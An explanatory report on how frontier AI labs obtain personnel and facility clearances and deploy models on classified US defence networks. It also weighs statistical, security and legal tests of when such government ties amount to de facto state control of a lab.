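# Security clearances, classified deployments and counterintelligence ties at frontier AI labs

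## How a company enters classified work

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, develop the most capable general AI models and sell mostly to the public and ordinary businesses. Several now also employ people with security clearances, configure versions of their products for government use, supply models to the parts of the US government that handle secrets, and work with the FBI and the intelligence agencies against foreign spying. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle.

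A company needs more than such an agreement before its model can be used. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract and that others were still settling the details. The government has to approve both the company and the individual employee before that employee may read a classified document. It also has to approve the system that hosts a model before the model may process classified data. Each approval has its own rules and queue.

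### The levels

The US government classifies information by how much its disclosure could damage national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A clearance covers its own level and those below it, but the holder may see only the information their job requires, a condition officials call "need to know".

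Some information is restricted beyond its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs protect certain weapons and operations. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to either. The agency that controls the compartment or program must also accept the person, brief them on its rules and have them sign a secrecy agreement. This also takes time. In March 2026, contractors complained that they had seen no progress on SCI nominations for more than a year, according to the minutes of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC, 2026), where officials and industry discuss the rules for classified contracting. A Pentagon official replied by praising an Air Force pilot program that had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent, and promised to argue for extending it.

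### Clearing a person

A personnel clearance is a government decision that a named person may receive classified information up to a stated level. People cannot apply on their own; an agency, or a contractor involved in classified work, must sponsor them for a job that requires access. With narrow exceptions, they must be US citizens.

The candidate first fills out a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that vets most contractors and their staff, then investigates. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly check records. For Top Secret, they also interview the candidate and people who know them. An adjudicator then reviews the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

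ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported the processing times that DCSA presented to industry in September 2026. An initial Secret clearance took 197 days on average: 21 to start the case, 59 to investigate and 117 to decide. Top Secret took 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave lower totals from earlier in the year, 156 and 227 days, but these covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so the difference between the two sets doesn't show how much the service has worsened.

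In the new industry averages, the decision takes longer than the investigation at both levels, and about twice as long for Secret. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, still describes the investigation as the longest phase. In March, a DCSA adviser gave NISPPAC the likely reason that decisions now take longer. Investigators had worked through their backlog and sent those cases to the adjudicators, who then had 9,000 cases waiting in the tier that includes Secret and 3,000 in the tier that includes Top Secret.

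The director of the Pentagon office that hears contested industrial cases told the same meeting that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. But that figure covers only people whom employers chose to nominate, and a lab is unlikely to nominate someone it expects to fail.

Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five years or so. It now runs automated checks on them all the time, a process called continuous vetting, and ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. One data source is the FBI's Rap Back service, which matches fingerprints on file against new criminal records. An alert does not by itself end a clearance, but while it is open it can stop an employee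 from moving to a new contract or program, and contractors complain that DCSA has no deadline for resolving alerts.

Clearances create ongoing administrative work for the employer. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance checks, access nominations, visit requests, and briefings and debriefings for people joining or leaving a program. The specialist also advises staff on which life events they must report. OpenAI prefers applicants who hold Top Secret eligibility and current SCI access.

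### Clearing a company

Despite its name, a facility clearance applies more to a company than to a building. It makes the company eligible to do classified work up to a stated level. The governing rule is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under its central section, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The need may arise as early as the bidding stage. Sponsors often fail to show this need. Of the five common reasons for rejection listed in a DCSA briefing, two come down to the lack of a real need, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruiter's blog.

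The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business dealings. It must also be free of foreign ownership or influence that DCSA judges incompatible with the national interest. This condition can extend to the details of a company's finances and board.

Three of its people must hold clearances for as long as the company does:

- the senior management official, usually the chief executive;
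- the facility security officer, who runs the security program day to day;
- the senior official for insider threats, who looks for employees likely to leak or steal.

The two security officials must be US citizens and employees. DCSA can add other directors and executives to the list, or let the company formally exclude some of them from access to classified information. If a lab's founder is also its chief executive, the company's eligibility depends partly on that person's questionnaire.

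Some firms keep the burden of a clearance away from their main business by using a subsidiary structured to do only government work, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer. But DCSA examines the parent and subsidiary separately, and if it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, the parent must hold one at the subsidiary's level or higher.

A company cleared to see classified material needs a second approval to keep classified documents or computers on its own premises, covering its rooms, locks, alarms and procedures. Rooms for SCI must meet a stricter standard, ICD 705, which covers such things as walls, doors and the leakage of sound and electronic signals. Industry representatives complained to NISPPAC that accreditation of facilities takes 12 to 18 months, a figure that comes from the contractors themselves. They also reported that since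 January 2026, companies that follow DCSA's procedures may approve their own open storage areas, which are rooms where classified material can be left outside a safe.

OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, an advertisement for a security officer in San Francisco, shows fairly well what this means inside a lab. The officer helps build and accredit secure rooms, maintains readiness checks, supports an insider-threat program, controls sensitive material, and handles federal inspections and incident investigations. Job advertisements are unusually good evidence in this field because Part 117 bars companies from using their facility clearance for promotion but lets them advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

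A facility clearance stays in force until DCSA or the company ends it. DCSA can revoke it if the company cannot or will not protect classified information. DCSA can also invalidate it temporarily, during which the company may not bid for new classified contracts and may continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. The agency can also close the clearance if the company no longer needs access, so a lab can keep its clearance only while some part of the government has classified work for it.

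### Getting a model onto a classified network

Even with cleared engineers and a locked room, a lab needs computers inside the government's networks before a soldier or analyst can use its model. For large models, that usually means a cloud, which is a data center whose operator rents out computing power.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the Pentagon's information technology. Under its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), a cloud service first needs a provisional authorization, which records that the Pentagon has examined the service and will let it host military work. An official responsible for part of the Pentagon then decides whether to accept the risk of running a particular system and, if so, grants an authority to operate. The AI model normally enters at this second step, as part of that system. DISA's *Cloud Computing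 Security Requirements Guide* stresses that provisional authorizations belong to services and not to companies, so a cloud operator's approval for one product does not cover its later products.

The Pentagon assigns these environments an impact level (IL) based on the data they may hold. IL2 is for material cleared for public release. IL4 and IL5 are for sensitive but unclassified data, and IL5 can also host unclassified national security systems. IL6 is the first level for classified data, up to Secret.

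Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes the IL6 rules and describes the company's own Secret cloud. The hardware must be dedicated and housed in a building approved for classified processing. The cloud counts as an enclave of SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret data, and connects to no other network, either for users' data or for administrators' control of the machines. Federal customers may share equipment with only software separating them, but non-federal customers must be on physically separate machines. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's cloud.

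This separation makes a model harder to update. A lab can replace the model on a public service overnight, but on a closed network somebody has to bring in the new model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and the software around them. Usually, the files are exported from the lab's systems, scanned for malicious code, carried across on controlled media or through a guarded one-way link, and then installed and tested inside. The change also goes through the change-control process that DISA prescribes, since a large enough alteration can invalidate the basis on which an official accepted the system. Routine maintenance is harder too. At the NISPPAC meeting, contractors asked for guidance on licensing and firmware updates where no internet connection is available to validate them. A classified copy of a model is therefore likely to lag behind the public one unless the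 contract funds faster updates.

Logs stay inside the classified system, because a record of what a user typed and what the model answered is as secret as the information in it. The agency that uses the model can read them. Cleared cloud administrators can too, as far as their duties and the contract allow. The lab's own staff can read them only if they hold the right clearance, have a need to know and have access to the system. DISA's guide provides for monitoring users as part of the Pentagon's program against insider threats, but that monitoring serves the government's purposes. A lab that scans traffic on its own servers to detect misuse of its public product cannot do the same from outside a classified system.

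### What IL7 means

The May 2026 agreements cover IL6 and Impact Level 7 (IL7), and public accounts of IL7 differ. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes it as an environment for "highly restricted data". Breaking Defense calls the label semi-official. DW, the German broadcaster, says both IL6 and IL7 cover data classified up to Secret, which does not explain how the two levels differ.

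DISA's own guide does not define IL7. In the January 2025 edition, the levels stop at IL6, and other policies cover missions above Secret. An earlier version had a section on clouds above Secret, titled "Beyond Level 6". DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The most natural reading is that IL7 refers to networks above Secret, since IL6 already covers Secret and the Pentagon lists IL6 and IL7 separately. But that is an inference, so outsiders can learn less than it seems from a claim that some model "runs at IL7".

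### Direct sale and the cleared intermediary

A lab can sell to a classified customer directly or through a company that already does classified work. Palantir is one such intermediary. It is a data-analysis contractor, and the military and intelligence agencies use its software widely. AWS and Microsoft can also serve as intermediaries because they operate accredited clouds.

In a direct sale, the lab signs the contract with the agency and answers to it as the prime contractor. If the contract requires access to classified information, the lab needs a facility clearance, even when subcontractors do all the classified handling. The eCFR text requires the lab's clearance to be at least as high as its subcontractors' clearances. The lab still needs its own clearance if it rents a cleared cloud.

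When an intermediary holds the contract, most of the approvals are already in place. AWS describes its provisional authorization as a reusable certification that shortens the time a military customer needs to assess and authorize its own system. The lab can give the intermediary unclassified model files, which the intermediary's cleared staff then install and run. Part 117 implies that a lab that never needs classified information needs no facility clearance and could not find a sponsor for one. If the lab later wants its own engineers to take part in the classified work, the intermediary, as a cleared contractor, can sponsor it for a facility clearance.

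The drawback of the shortcut is that the lab's terms of use reach the government through another company's contract, and the lab has to go through that company's administrators for any record of how people use the model. The two arrangements also overlap in practice. The Pentagon's list of May 2026 includes both model developers and cloud operators, so a lab may have a direct agreement and still depend on another company's accredited machines.

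### One company, start to finish

Suppose a fictional American lab called Fernhill has no cleared employees and no troublesome foreign investors. It wins a contract to adapt its model for a Pentagon office. The work is classified Secret, and Fernhill wants to do it on its own premises.

The contracting office sponsors Fernhill and DCSA accepts the package. Under the published deadlines, Fernhill has 20 days from acceptance to deliver its governance documents and forms, and 45 days to submit fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers. The table shows the timeline if Fernhill uses all of the time allowed, every later stage takes the most recent average time, and work on the secure room begins at once.

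| Stage | Time | Day on which it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and forms | due 20 days after acceptance (*Getting a Facility Clearance*) | 20 |
| Managers' fingerprints and investigation requests | due 45 days after acceptance (*Getting a Facility Clearance*) | 45 |
| Investigation, Secret | 59 days on average (ClearanceJobs) | 104 |
| Decision, Secret | 117 days on average (ClearanceJobs) | 221 |
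| Accreditation of the secure room | 12 to 18 months, industry's figure (NISPPAC) | about 365 to 548 |
| Authorization of Fernhill's classified computers | 64 days on average (NISPPAC) | about 429 to 612 |

So Fernhill's managers have their clearances after a little over seven months, and its own classified computers are ready after 14 to 20 months. The table omits the facility clearance itself because DCSA gives no overall timeline for it. *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (Mudd, Johns and Wagner, 2020), a briefing by DCSA staff, gives the last official average as 180 days, or about a year where foreign ownership needed a remedy. It also gives 56 days for a Secret personnel clearance. Personnel clearances now take much longer, so 180 days looks too low. The averages also understate Fernhill's wait, because several managers need clearances and the company must wait for the slowest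 one.

Fernhill has ways to speed this up. DCSA may, at its sole discretion, issue an interim facility clearance while the full investigations continue. If Fernhill designates engineers during the bid or negotiation, they can go through vetting alongside the managers instead of waiting until day 221 to begin. Fernhill can also hire people who already hold clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to two days to approve the transfer of a clearance within the Pentagon's system. Even these recruits cannot see classified information for Fernhill until the company has its own interim or final clearance.

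The room takes the longest but is the easiest step to avoid. Fernhill's engineers could work at a government site. Congress has also created a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities rent classified systems from a provider, though a well-funded lab may not qualify as small. Or Fernhill could put its model in a cloud that already has IL6 authorization. The Pentagon office would still have to grant an authority to operate. The 64-day average doesn't show how long that takes, because it comes from DCSA's work on contractors' own systems, which the agency has to finish within 90 days. When the eight agreements of May 2026 became public, Federal News Network could not determine when the models would be available on the classified networks.

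Fernhill now has ties to the government that an ordinary software supplier lacks. Some of its people, including whoever runs it, hold clearances that officials can withdraw. Its model runs on networks that the company can enter only with approval. It will probably maintain a version for the government separate from the public one, and may lose track of what happens to that version after delivery. Because a cleared company has to monitor its own staff and report suspicious contacts, its security team deals regularly with counterintelligence officers. None of these ties gives the government a share in the company or a seat on its board, but it is unclear how much a lab can come to rely on them before the government is in effect deciding its main policies.

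## What counts as state control of a company

De facto state control is a government's power to decide a company's main policies without owning it. Every government decides some things for every company, through taxes, safety rules and contracts, so the term needs a test that would classify most companies as independent. Statisticians already have tests for which companies belong to the public sector, security officials for when a foreign investor has too much power over a company that handles secrets, and judges for when a private organization's act was really the government's. None of these tests was designed for AI labs, and their results can conflict.

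### How statisticians decide

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for measuring economies. Statisticians who follow it must assign every company to the public or private sector, partly because the debts of public sector companies count as public sector debt. Paragraph 4.80 of the 2008 edition lists eight indicators of government control. A draft chapter for the 2025 edition, from the UN Statistics Division, repeats them almost word for word. The Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records no substantive objection to the draft's clarity or to its treatment of the agreed changes. The full 2025 edition is now on the Division's *National Accounts* page, but it still awaits its final edit.

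Control here means the ability to determine a company's "general corporate policy", which covers its key financial and operating policies. Day-to-day management and technical judgment don't count. The draft gives the example of a company that certifies aircraft. A government that sets the airworthiness criteria may well be determining the company's policy, even if it never decides whether a particular aircraft passes. By the same reasoning, a government that dictated what a lab's model may tell users about weapons would be setting the lab's policy, even if no official ever read the model's answers.

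The manual doesn't rank the eight indicators, but its wording gives some of them much more weight than others.

| Indicator | What points to control | Is it enough alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting majority | Public bodies together hold more than half of the votes | Normally |
| Board | The government can appoint or remove most directors | Usually |
| Key personnel | It chooses the chief executive, chair or finance director | Possibly, if its hold on the board is weak |
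| Key committees | Public-sector members are a majority on the committees that set main policies | Possibly |
| Golden share or option | A special share, or a right to buy shares, gives the government extra powers | Only if those powers let it determine general policy |
| Regulation | Rules effectively dictate how the company does business | Only in extreme cases |
| Dominant customer | The company sells only to public bodies | Only if public influence keeps it from taking other customers |
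| Loans | The government sets unusually strict terms, or nobody else would lend | Suggestive; usually needs support from other indicators |

Statisticians can conclude that a state controls a company by combining several weak indicators. According to the draft, this takes judgment, and statisticians need only judge similar cases alike.

A golden share is a special share whose holder has powers that ordinary shareholders lack. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received one. It lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. These vetoes give the president real power over the company, but they don't by themselves let the president choose its strategy. Under the SNA, whether they amount to control would depend on how much of the strategy they cover.

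Two other rules in the manual matter for contractors. First, general laws and industry-wide regulations do not count as control of the companies under them. Second, the manual treats a company as in charge of its own policy if the company alone decides whether to take public money or do business with a public body. The second rule seems too generous, because it doesn't account for a company that has the legal right to end a contract but can't afford to.

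The manual also tells statisticians to consider a government's powers in normal conditions and disregard what it could do in a war or a natural disaster. Otherwise, a law that let a government requisition factories in wartime could make every manufacturer count as state-controlled. This rule is sensible for economic statistics but less helpful for a company whose product a government customer might treat as a matter of national emergency.

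Other definitions differ on whether control without ownership is enough. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which counts a company as state-owned if the state holds most of the votes or has "an equivalent degree of control". The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets disclosure standards for oil, gas and mining, requires the state to own at least a majority, so a company the government controlled entirely by contract would still be private. Under the SNA, as under the OECD definition, control without ownership is enough. A task-force text behind the SNA's indicators, which the IMF has published, adds that control can be established without asking who benefits financially, so a government may control a company and never receive a dividend.

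### When a foreign investor has too much power

The US government uses a much broader test when the possible controller is foreign. Part 117, the rule on facility clearances, uses the term foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that may expose classified information or harm classified work. The power may be direct or indirect, and it counts "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable".

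A foreign fund's contractual right to remove a company's chief executive counts as control even if the fund has never used it. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the rule for reviewing foreign investments, includes powers that nobody has exercised, and eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, part of a government-wide directive, also starts from the power to direct or decide. Under *904.7101 Definitions*, a rule for government contracts, a foreign government effectively controls a company if it can control or influence the choice of the company's officers or most of its directors, whether through ownership, contract or law.

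If DCSA's test were applied to the US government's own influence, almost every large military contractor would meet it, so it is a poor threshold for de facto state control. DCSA wants to catch influence early because one leak can do lasting damage, while a false alarm does little harm. Still, its approach corrects a weakness in the SNA, since a company may change its behavior because of a power that an official never uses.

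The rule matters to frontier labs because several have raised money abroad. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. SoftBank, a Japanese group, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, notes that a foreign interest of 5 percent can be enough to require a remedy. Whether a remedy is required depends on the votes and rights attached to the investment, and on which legal entity holds the clearance.

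Each successive remedy restricts the foreign owner more. Suppose Fernhill, the fictional lab from the previous section, sells 8 percent of its voting shares to a Gulf fund but gives it no right to a board seat. A board resolution may then be enough. Fernhill's directors formally acknowledge the holding and promise to keep the fund away from classified information, and the fund gives up little else. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes a similar case, in which a British national owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director.

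If the fund held 20 percent and could name a director, Fernhill would need a security control agreement. The fund's director could take part in ordinary business but would have no access to classified information. Fernhill would also have to add at least one outside director, a cleared US citizen with no earlier ties to the company or the fund, and form a board committee to oversee security. According to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, this agreement does not limit the classified information the company itself may receive.

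If the fund bought 60 percent, it would effectively control Fernhill, and a special security agreement could apply. The fund could still put its people on the board, but the outside directors would have to outnumber them. Before Fernhill could access the most sensitive categories of information, including Top Secret and SCI, the government might have to find that this access served the national interest. Some owners from close allies are exempt from this step.

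A proxy agreement removes the access limits because the fund gives up its role in management. The fund hands its votes to government-approved US citizens, who run Fernhill independently of the fund. It keeps its profits and a right to consent to a few major decisions, such as a sale or merger. Under a voting trust, the fund also transfers legal title to the trustees, according to *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, an archived page from DSS, DCSA's predecessor.

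American security officials routinely separate ownership from control through standard agreements, whose templates DCSA publishes. Under such agreements, even a foreign investor that owns all of a company can receive its profits but have almost no say in its policy. De facto state control would be the reverse, with a government having a say in policy but no claim on the profits.

The remedies also give the US government some power over the company. DCSA decides which remedy is adequate and adapts it to the company, so a cleared lab that wants foreign capital may have to negotiate its board structure with a security agency. Under the SNA, even a veto over proposed directors can be a sign of control if it affects who can be appointed. But DCSA uses the remedies to keep the foreign owner out of classified work. It doesn't choose Fernhill's products or prices, and the proxy holders run the company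 for the owner's financial benefit.

### When a private act is the government's

Most of the US Constitution's limits apply to governments, not to private companies. Someone who sues a private company for violating their right to free speech, for example, must first show that the company's act can be attributed to the government. Lawyers call this the state-action requirement. It poses a narrower question than the one statisticians ask, because a court can attribute a single decision to the government while the company as a whole remains private.

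*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) concerned nursing homes in New York that decided to discharge patients or move them to less intensive care. The patients were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and argued that the Constitution entitled them to a fair procedure. The state licensed the homes, subsidized their costs and paid the medical bills of more than 90 percent of their patients. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the decisions were the homes' own, because they rested on medical judgments that the state had not dictated. The Court said that a government is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the government's, but not if it merely approved the decision.

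On the same day, the Court decided *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, about a private school that had dismissed several employees. Public money made up at least 90 percent of the school's budget, and 99 percent in one year. The Court found no state action in this case either. It compared the school to companies that build ships and submarines for the government, and said that a contractor does not act as the government just because all its work is for the government.

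The cases that went the other way depended on who ran the organization. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron sued after Amtrak refused to display his political billboard in a New York station. Although Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not a government agency, the Court held that it was part of the government for free-speech purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Court distinguished an earlier case about Conrail, a freight railroad where the government held board seats as a creditor, to protect the debts it guaranteed, rather than to set policy as it did at Amtrak.

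*Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) concerned a nominally private association that organized school sports. Public schools made up 84 percent of its members, their officials largely ran it, and state education officials sat on its governing bodies. Five of the nine justices found this "entwinement" enough to treat the association's enforcement of its rules as state action. The four dissenters objected that the Court had never found state action on that ground alone, and they worried about how many private organizations the new test would reach.

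These cases give much less weight to public funding than to the participation of public officials and institutions. A school with 99 percent public funding was treated as a private actor, while an association with 84 percent public membership was treated as a state actor. This suggests that a serving official with a vote on a lab's board would matter more than a large contract. A retired general on the board or an employee with a clearance would not count for much under *Lebron* or *Brentwood*, because the general is legally a private citizen and the employee still works for the company.

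A company's victory in a state-action case is weak evidence that it is independent. Judges have a reason to define state action narrowly, since a broad definition would subject many private bodies to constitutional limits. But *Blum* distinguishes between a government that pays for a decision and one that forces it, a difference that neither the statisticians nor DCSA makes central. The same lab might fire an engineer as a private employer and cut off a user because an official threatened it. Only the second decision could count as state action.

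### An arms maker as an example

Lockheed Martin, the American company that makes the F-35 fighter, shows how these tests apply to a company that gets most of its sales from government. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives sales of $75.0 billion. About 72 percent came from the US government, including 63 percent from the Pentagon, according to Medici List, an automated summary of the company's annual filing. That comes to about $54 billion, of which the Pentagon paid about $47 billion. The F-35 alone brought in 27 percent of sales, or about $20 billion, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, though foreign buyers paid part of that.

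Most of the SNA's indicators suggest that Lockheed is a private company, and US statisticians treat it as one. Its 230 million common shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and its shareholders elect the board. The government holds no golden share in it, and it doesn't depend on the government for loans. It does depend on government purchases, and could not survive in its present form without them.

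The customer indicator is harder to apply. The remaining 28 percent of sales, about $21 billion, came from outside the US government, and under the SNA even a minority of private customers usually implies some independence. However, most of Lockheed's other customers are foreign governments, and it can't sell them a fighter without the US government's permission, so these sales give it less independence than $21 billion from ordinary businesses would. But every American arms maker faces the same export controls, and the SNA says that rules that apply to a whole industry don't count as control of one company.

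The government also strongly influences what Lockheed makes. The Pentagon sets the requirements for the F-35 and plans to buy 2,456 of them. In 2026, Lockheed agreed to seven-year deals to triple production of one interceptor missile and quadruple production of another. The government has certain rights in technology that Lockheed develops under its contracts, and may let competitors use it. In January 2026, President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to write terms into future contracts that would bar share buybacks and dividends while a contractor was underperforming. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1969 that the big arms makers were already public-sector companies in all but name.

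But the Pentagon also depends on Lockheed, and a share of sales doesn't measure that. The Pentagon can't buy the F-35 from anyone else. Lockheed had a backlog of $193.6 billion at the end of 2025, more than two and a half years of sales. The government can usually cancel a contract for its own convenience, but cancelling would leave the Pentagon short of aircraft and missiles.

The 72 percent figure does little to establish whether the state controls Lockheed. If the government gained the right to appoint most of Lockheed's directors, statisticians would probably move the company into the public sector even if its sales stayed the same. A brewery that the government owned outright would be public even if it sold nothing to public bodies. And a company that earned only 5 percent of its revenue from the government could be easier to direct than Lockheed if officials could cut it off from the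 customers who supplied the other 95 percent. The labs look more like this last company than like Lockheed, because they sell mostly to businesses and the public.

### Four questions to ask of a lab

None of the three tests fits a lab exactly. The statisticians ignore what a company would lose by leaving, DCSA counts almost any influence, and the courts look at one act at a time. Four questions capture what the tests have in common, and outsiders can obtain at least some of the evidence needed to answer each one. A single answer that points to government control does not necessarily establish it, unless the power is as broad as the right to appoint the board.

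State control depends partly on whether a company can refuse government requests. The best evidence is how officials responded when a lab did refuse. If the lab only lost the contract, the government acted as any customer might. If officials then targeted the lab's other business, they were using a power that ordinary customers don't have, and the discussion of coercion in *Blum* becomes relevant.

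A government contract may give a lab the right to end it, but the lab's dependence on classified work determines whether it can realistically use that right. That dependence includes the revenue and permissions, such as clearances and network access, that the lab would lose by leaving, and the time it would need to replace them.

Statisticians and the court in *Lebron* give the most weight to the power to choose a company's directors and top executives. Clearances give the government less influence. It can keep someone out of a job that requires a clearance, but the company still decides whom to nominate for that job and whom to hire for all others.

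One test of state control is whether the government decides what a company's main product does and who gets it. For most labs, that product is the model they sell to everyone. An agency that orders special safeguards for its own version is specifying a purchase, much as the Pentagon does with a fighter. If the government set the rules for the public model, or decided which companies and countries may use it, it would be deciding the lab's general corporate policy.

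## Three views of where classified work leads

Some people see a classified contract as a sale that threatens a lab's independence no more than any other large order does. Others see it as one of many ties through which a government comes to control a company it doesn't own. Still others think the government is the weaker party, because its forces are coming to rely on tools that a private company can change or withdraw.

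This disagreement became much more public in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over military uses of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that the clash brought into the open the question of when a government would decide that a lab is too important to leave in private hands, which had mostly been discussed in AI safety circles and classified policy discussions. The essay warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. None of the three views requires the government to own a lab.

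### An ordinary supplier

On the first view, the lab chose to do classified work, sells mostly to other customers and can stop doing that work. If all of that is true, the government has only the power of a large customer. The government can specify what it buys and take its money elsewhere, but the lab's board still decides the company's general policy.

OpenAI has described its Pentagon agreement as a choice of this kind. It argues that the only good way forward requires "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process", and says it wants the people who defend the United States to have the best tools (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon had shown "a deep respect for safety and a desire to partner" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, 2026).

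OpenAI also stresses the control it kept. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* quotes its claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters, classifiers and monitoring it runs around the model. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* quotes another assurance, that cleared OpenAI staff remain involved. OpenAI has an obvious reason to describe its own contract this way, so these statements are weak evidence of how the arrangement works in practice. Its public disagreement with its new customer is more telling. OpenAI said that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply-chain risk, and that it had told the government so.

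Officials also speak of buying and partnership. A White House fact sheet of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, offers partnerships to "willing private-sector companies" to protect American AI from foreign threats. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, assesses the same directive in separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the government's incentives as "commercial and collaborative". Labs get lucrative contracts, joint security research and intelligence about threats. The contractual penalty for breaking the terms is losing the contract.

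Cloud companies provide the best precedent for this view. Amazon won a contract to build a cloud for the CIA in 2013, and in 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud program worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies employ cleared staff and operate classified data centers, but few people would say that the government sets policy for Amazon's store or Microsoft's office software. Google even left Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018, and it was still on the Pentagon's list of companies approved for classified networks in 2026.

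On this view, the labs resemble the large makers of cars and electrical equipment that took big orders from the Pentagon and NASA in the 1960s while selling most of their output to consumers and industry. Specialized aerospace companies, by contrast, depended mainly on government work.

Microsoft has also shown that a company with classified contracts can promise to resist governments. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defense think tank, recalls that Microsoft told European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. An independent company would make such a promise, but Microsoft made it because its customers feared such an order, and a court might not side with the company.

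The comparison with cloud companies is limited because a lab's own policy is partly built into its product. A cloud operator mainly rents out machines, and the customer decides what to run on them. A lab supplies a model it has trained to refuse certain requests, which gives the lab and the Pentagon more to disagree about.

The premise that a lab can stop is also weaker than it sounds. Standard federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience but give the supplier no equivalent right, and the supplier must usually keep working during a dispute. A lab may therefore be free only to decline the next contract. That is still a real freedom, provided that the government doesn't respond by targeting the lab's other customers.

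### Control without ownership

John Kenneth Galbraith's argument about arms makers is the natural starting point for the second view. In *The New Industrial State*, he described how large companies that depend on specialized knowledge stop being separate from the agencies they serve. *Government and the Corporations*, a review of the book in The New Republic, says that such a company becomes "an extension of those parts of the federal bureaucracy" on which it most depends.

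Two years later Galbraith applied the idea to the arms industry in a New York Times article, which Stanton's *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry* lists as *The Big Defense Firms Are Really Public Firms and Should be Nationalized*. He argued that a specialized contractor depends on government orders it cannot replace. Its managers therefore plan together with the officials who buy from it, and the shareholders' ownership has little effect on what the company makes. Galbraith concluded that such a company was already public and that the law should recognize this. According to Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, his plan called for the government to give shareholders bonds in exchange for their stock once a company reached a certain level of dependence.

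The economist Milton Friedman replied in the same article that government intervention was "the problem, not the solution". He thought companies should be free to fail, and that losses are as important as profits. That is mainly an argument against Galbraith's remedy, since a contractor could be public in all but name and still be a bad candidate for nationalization.

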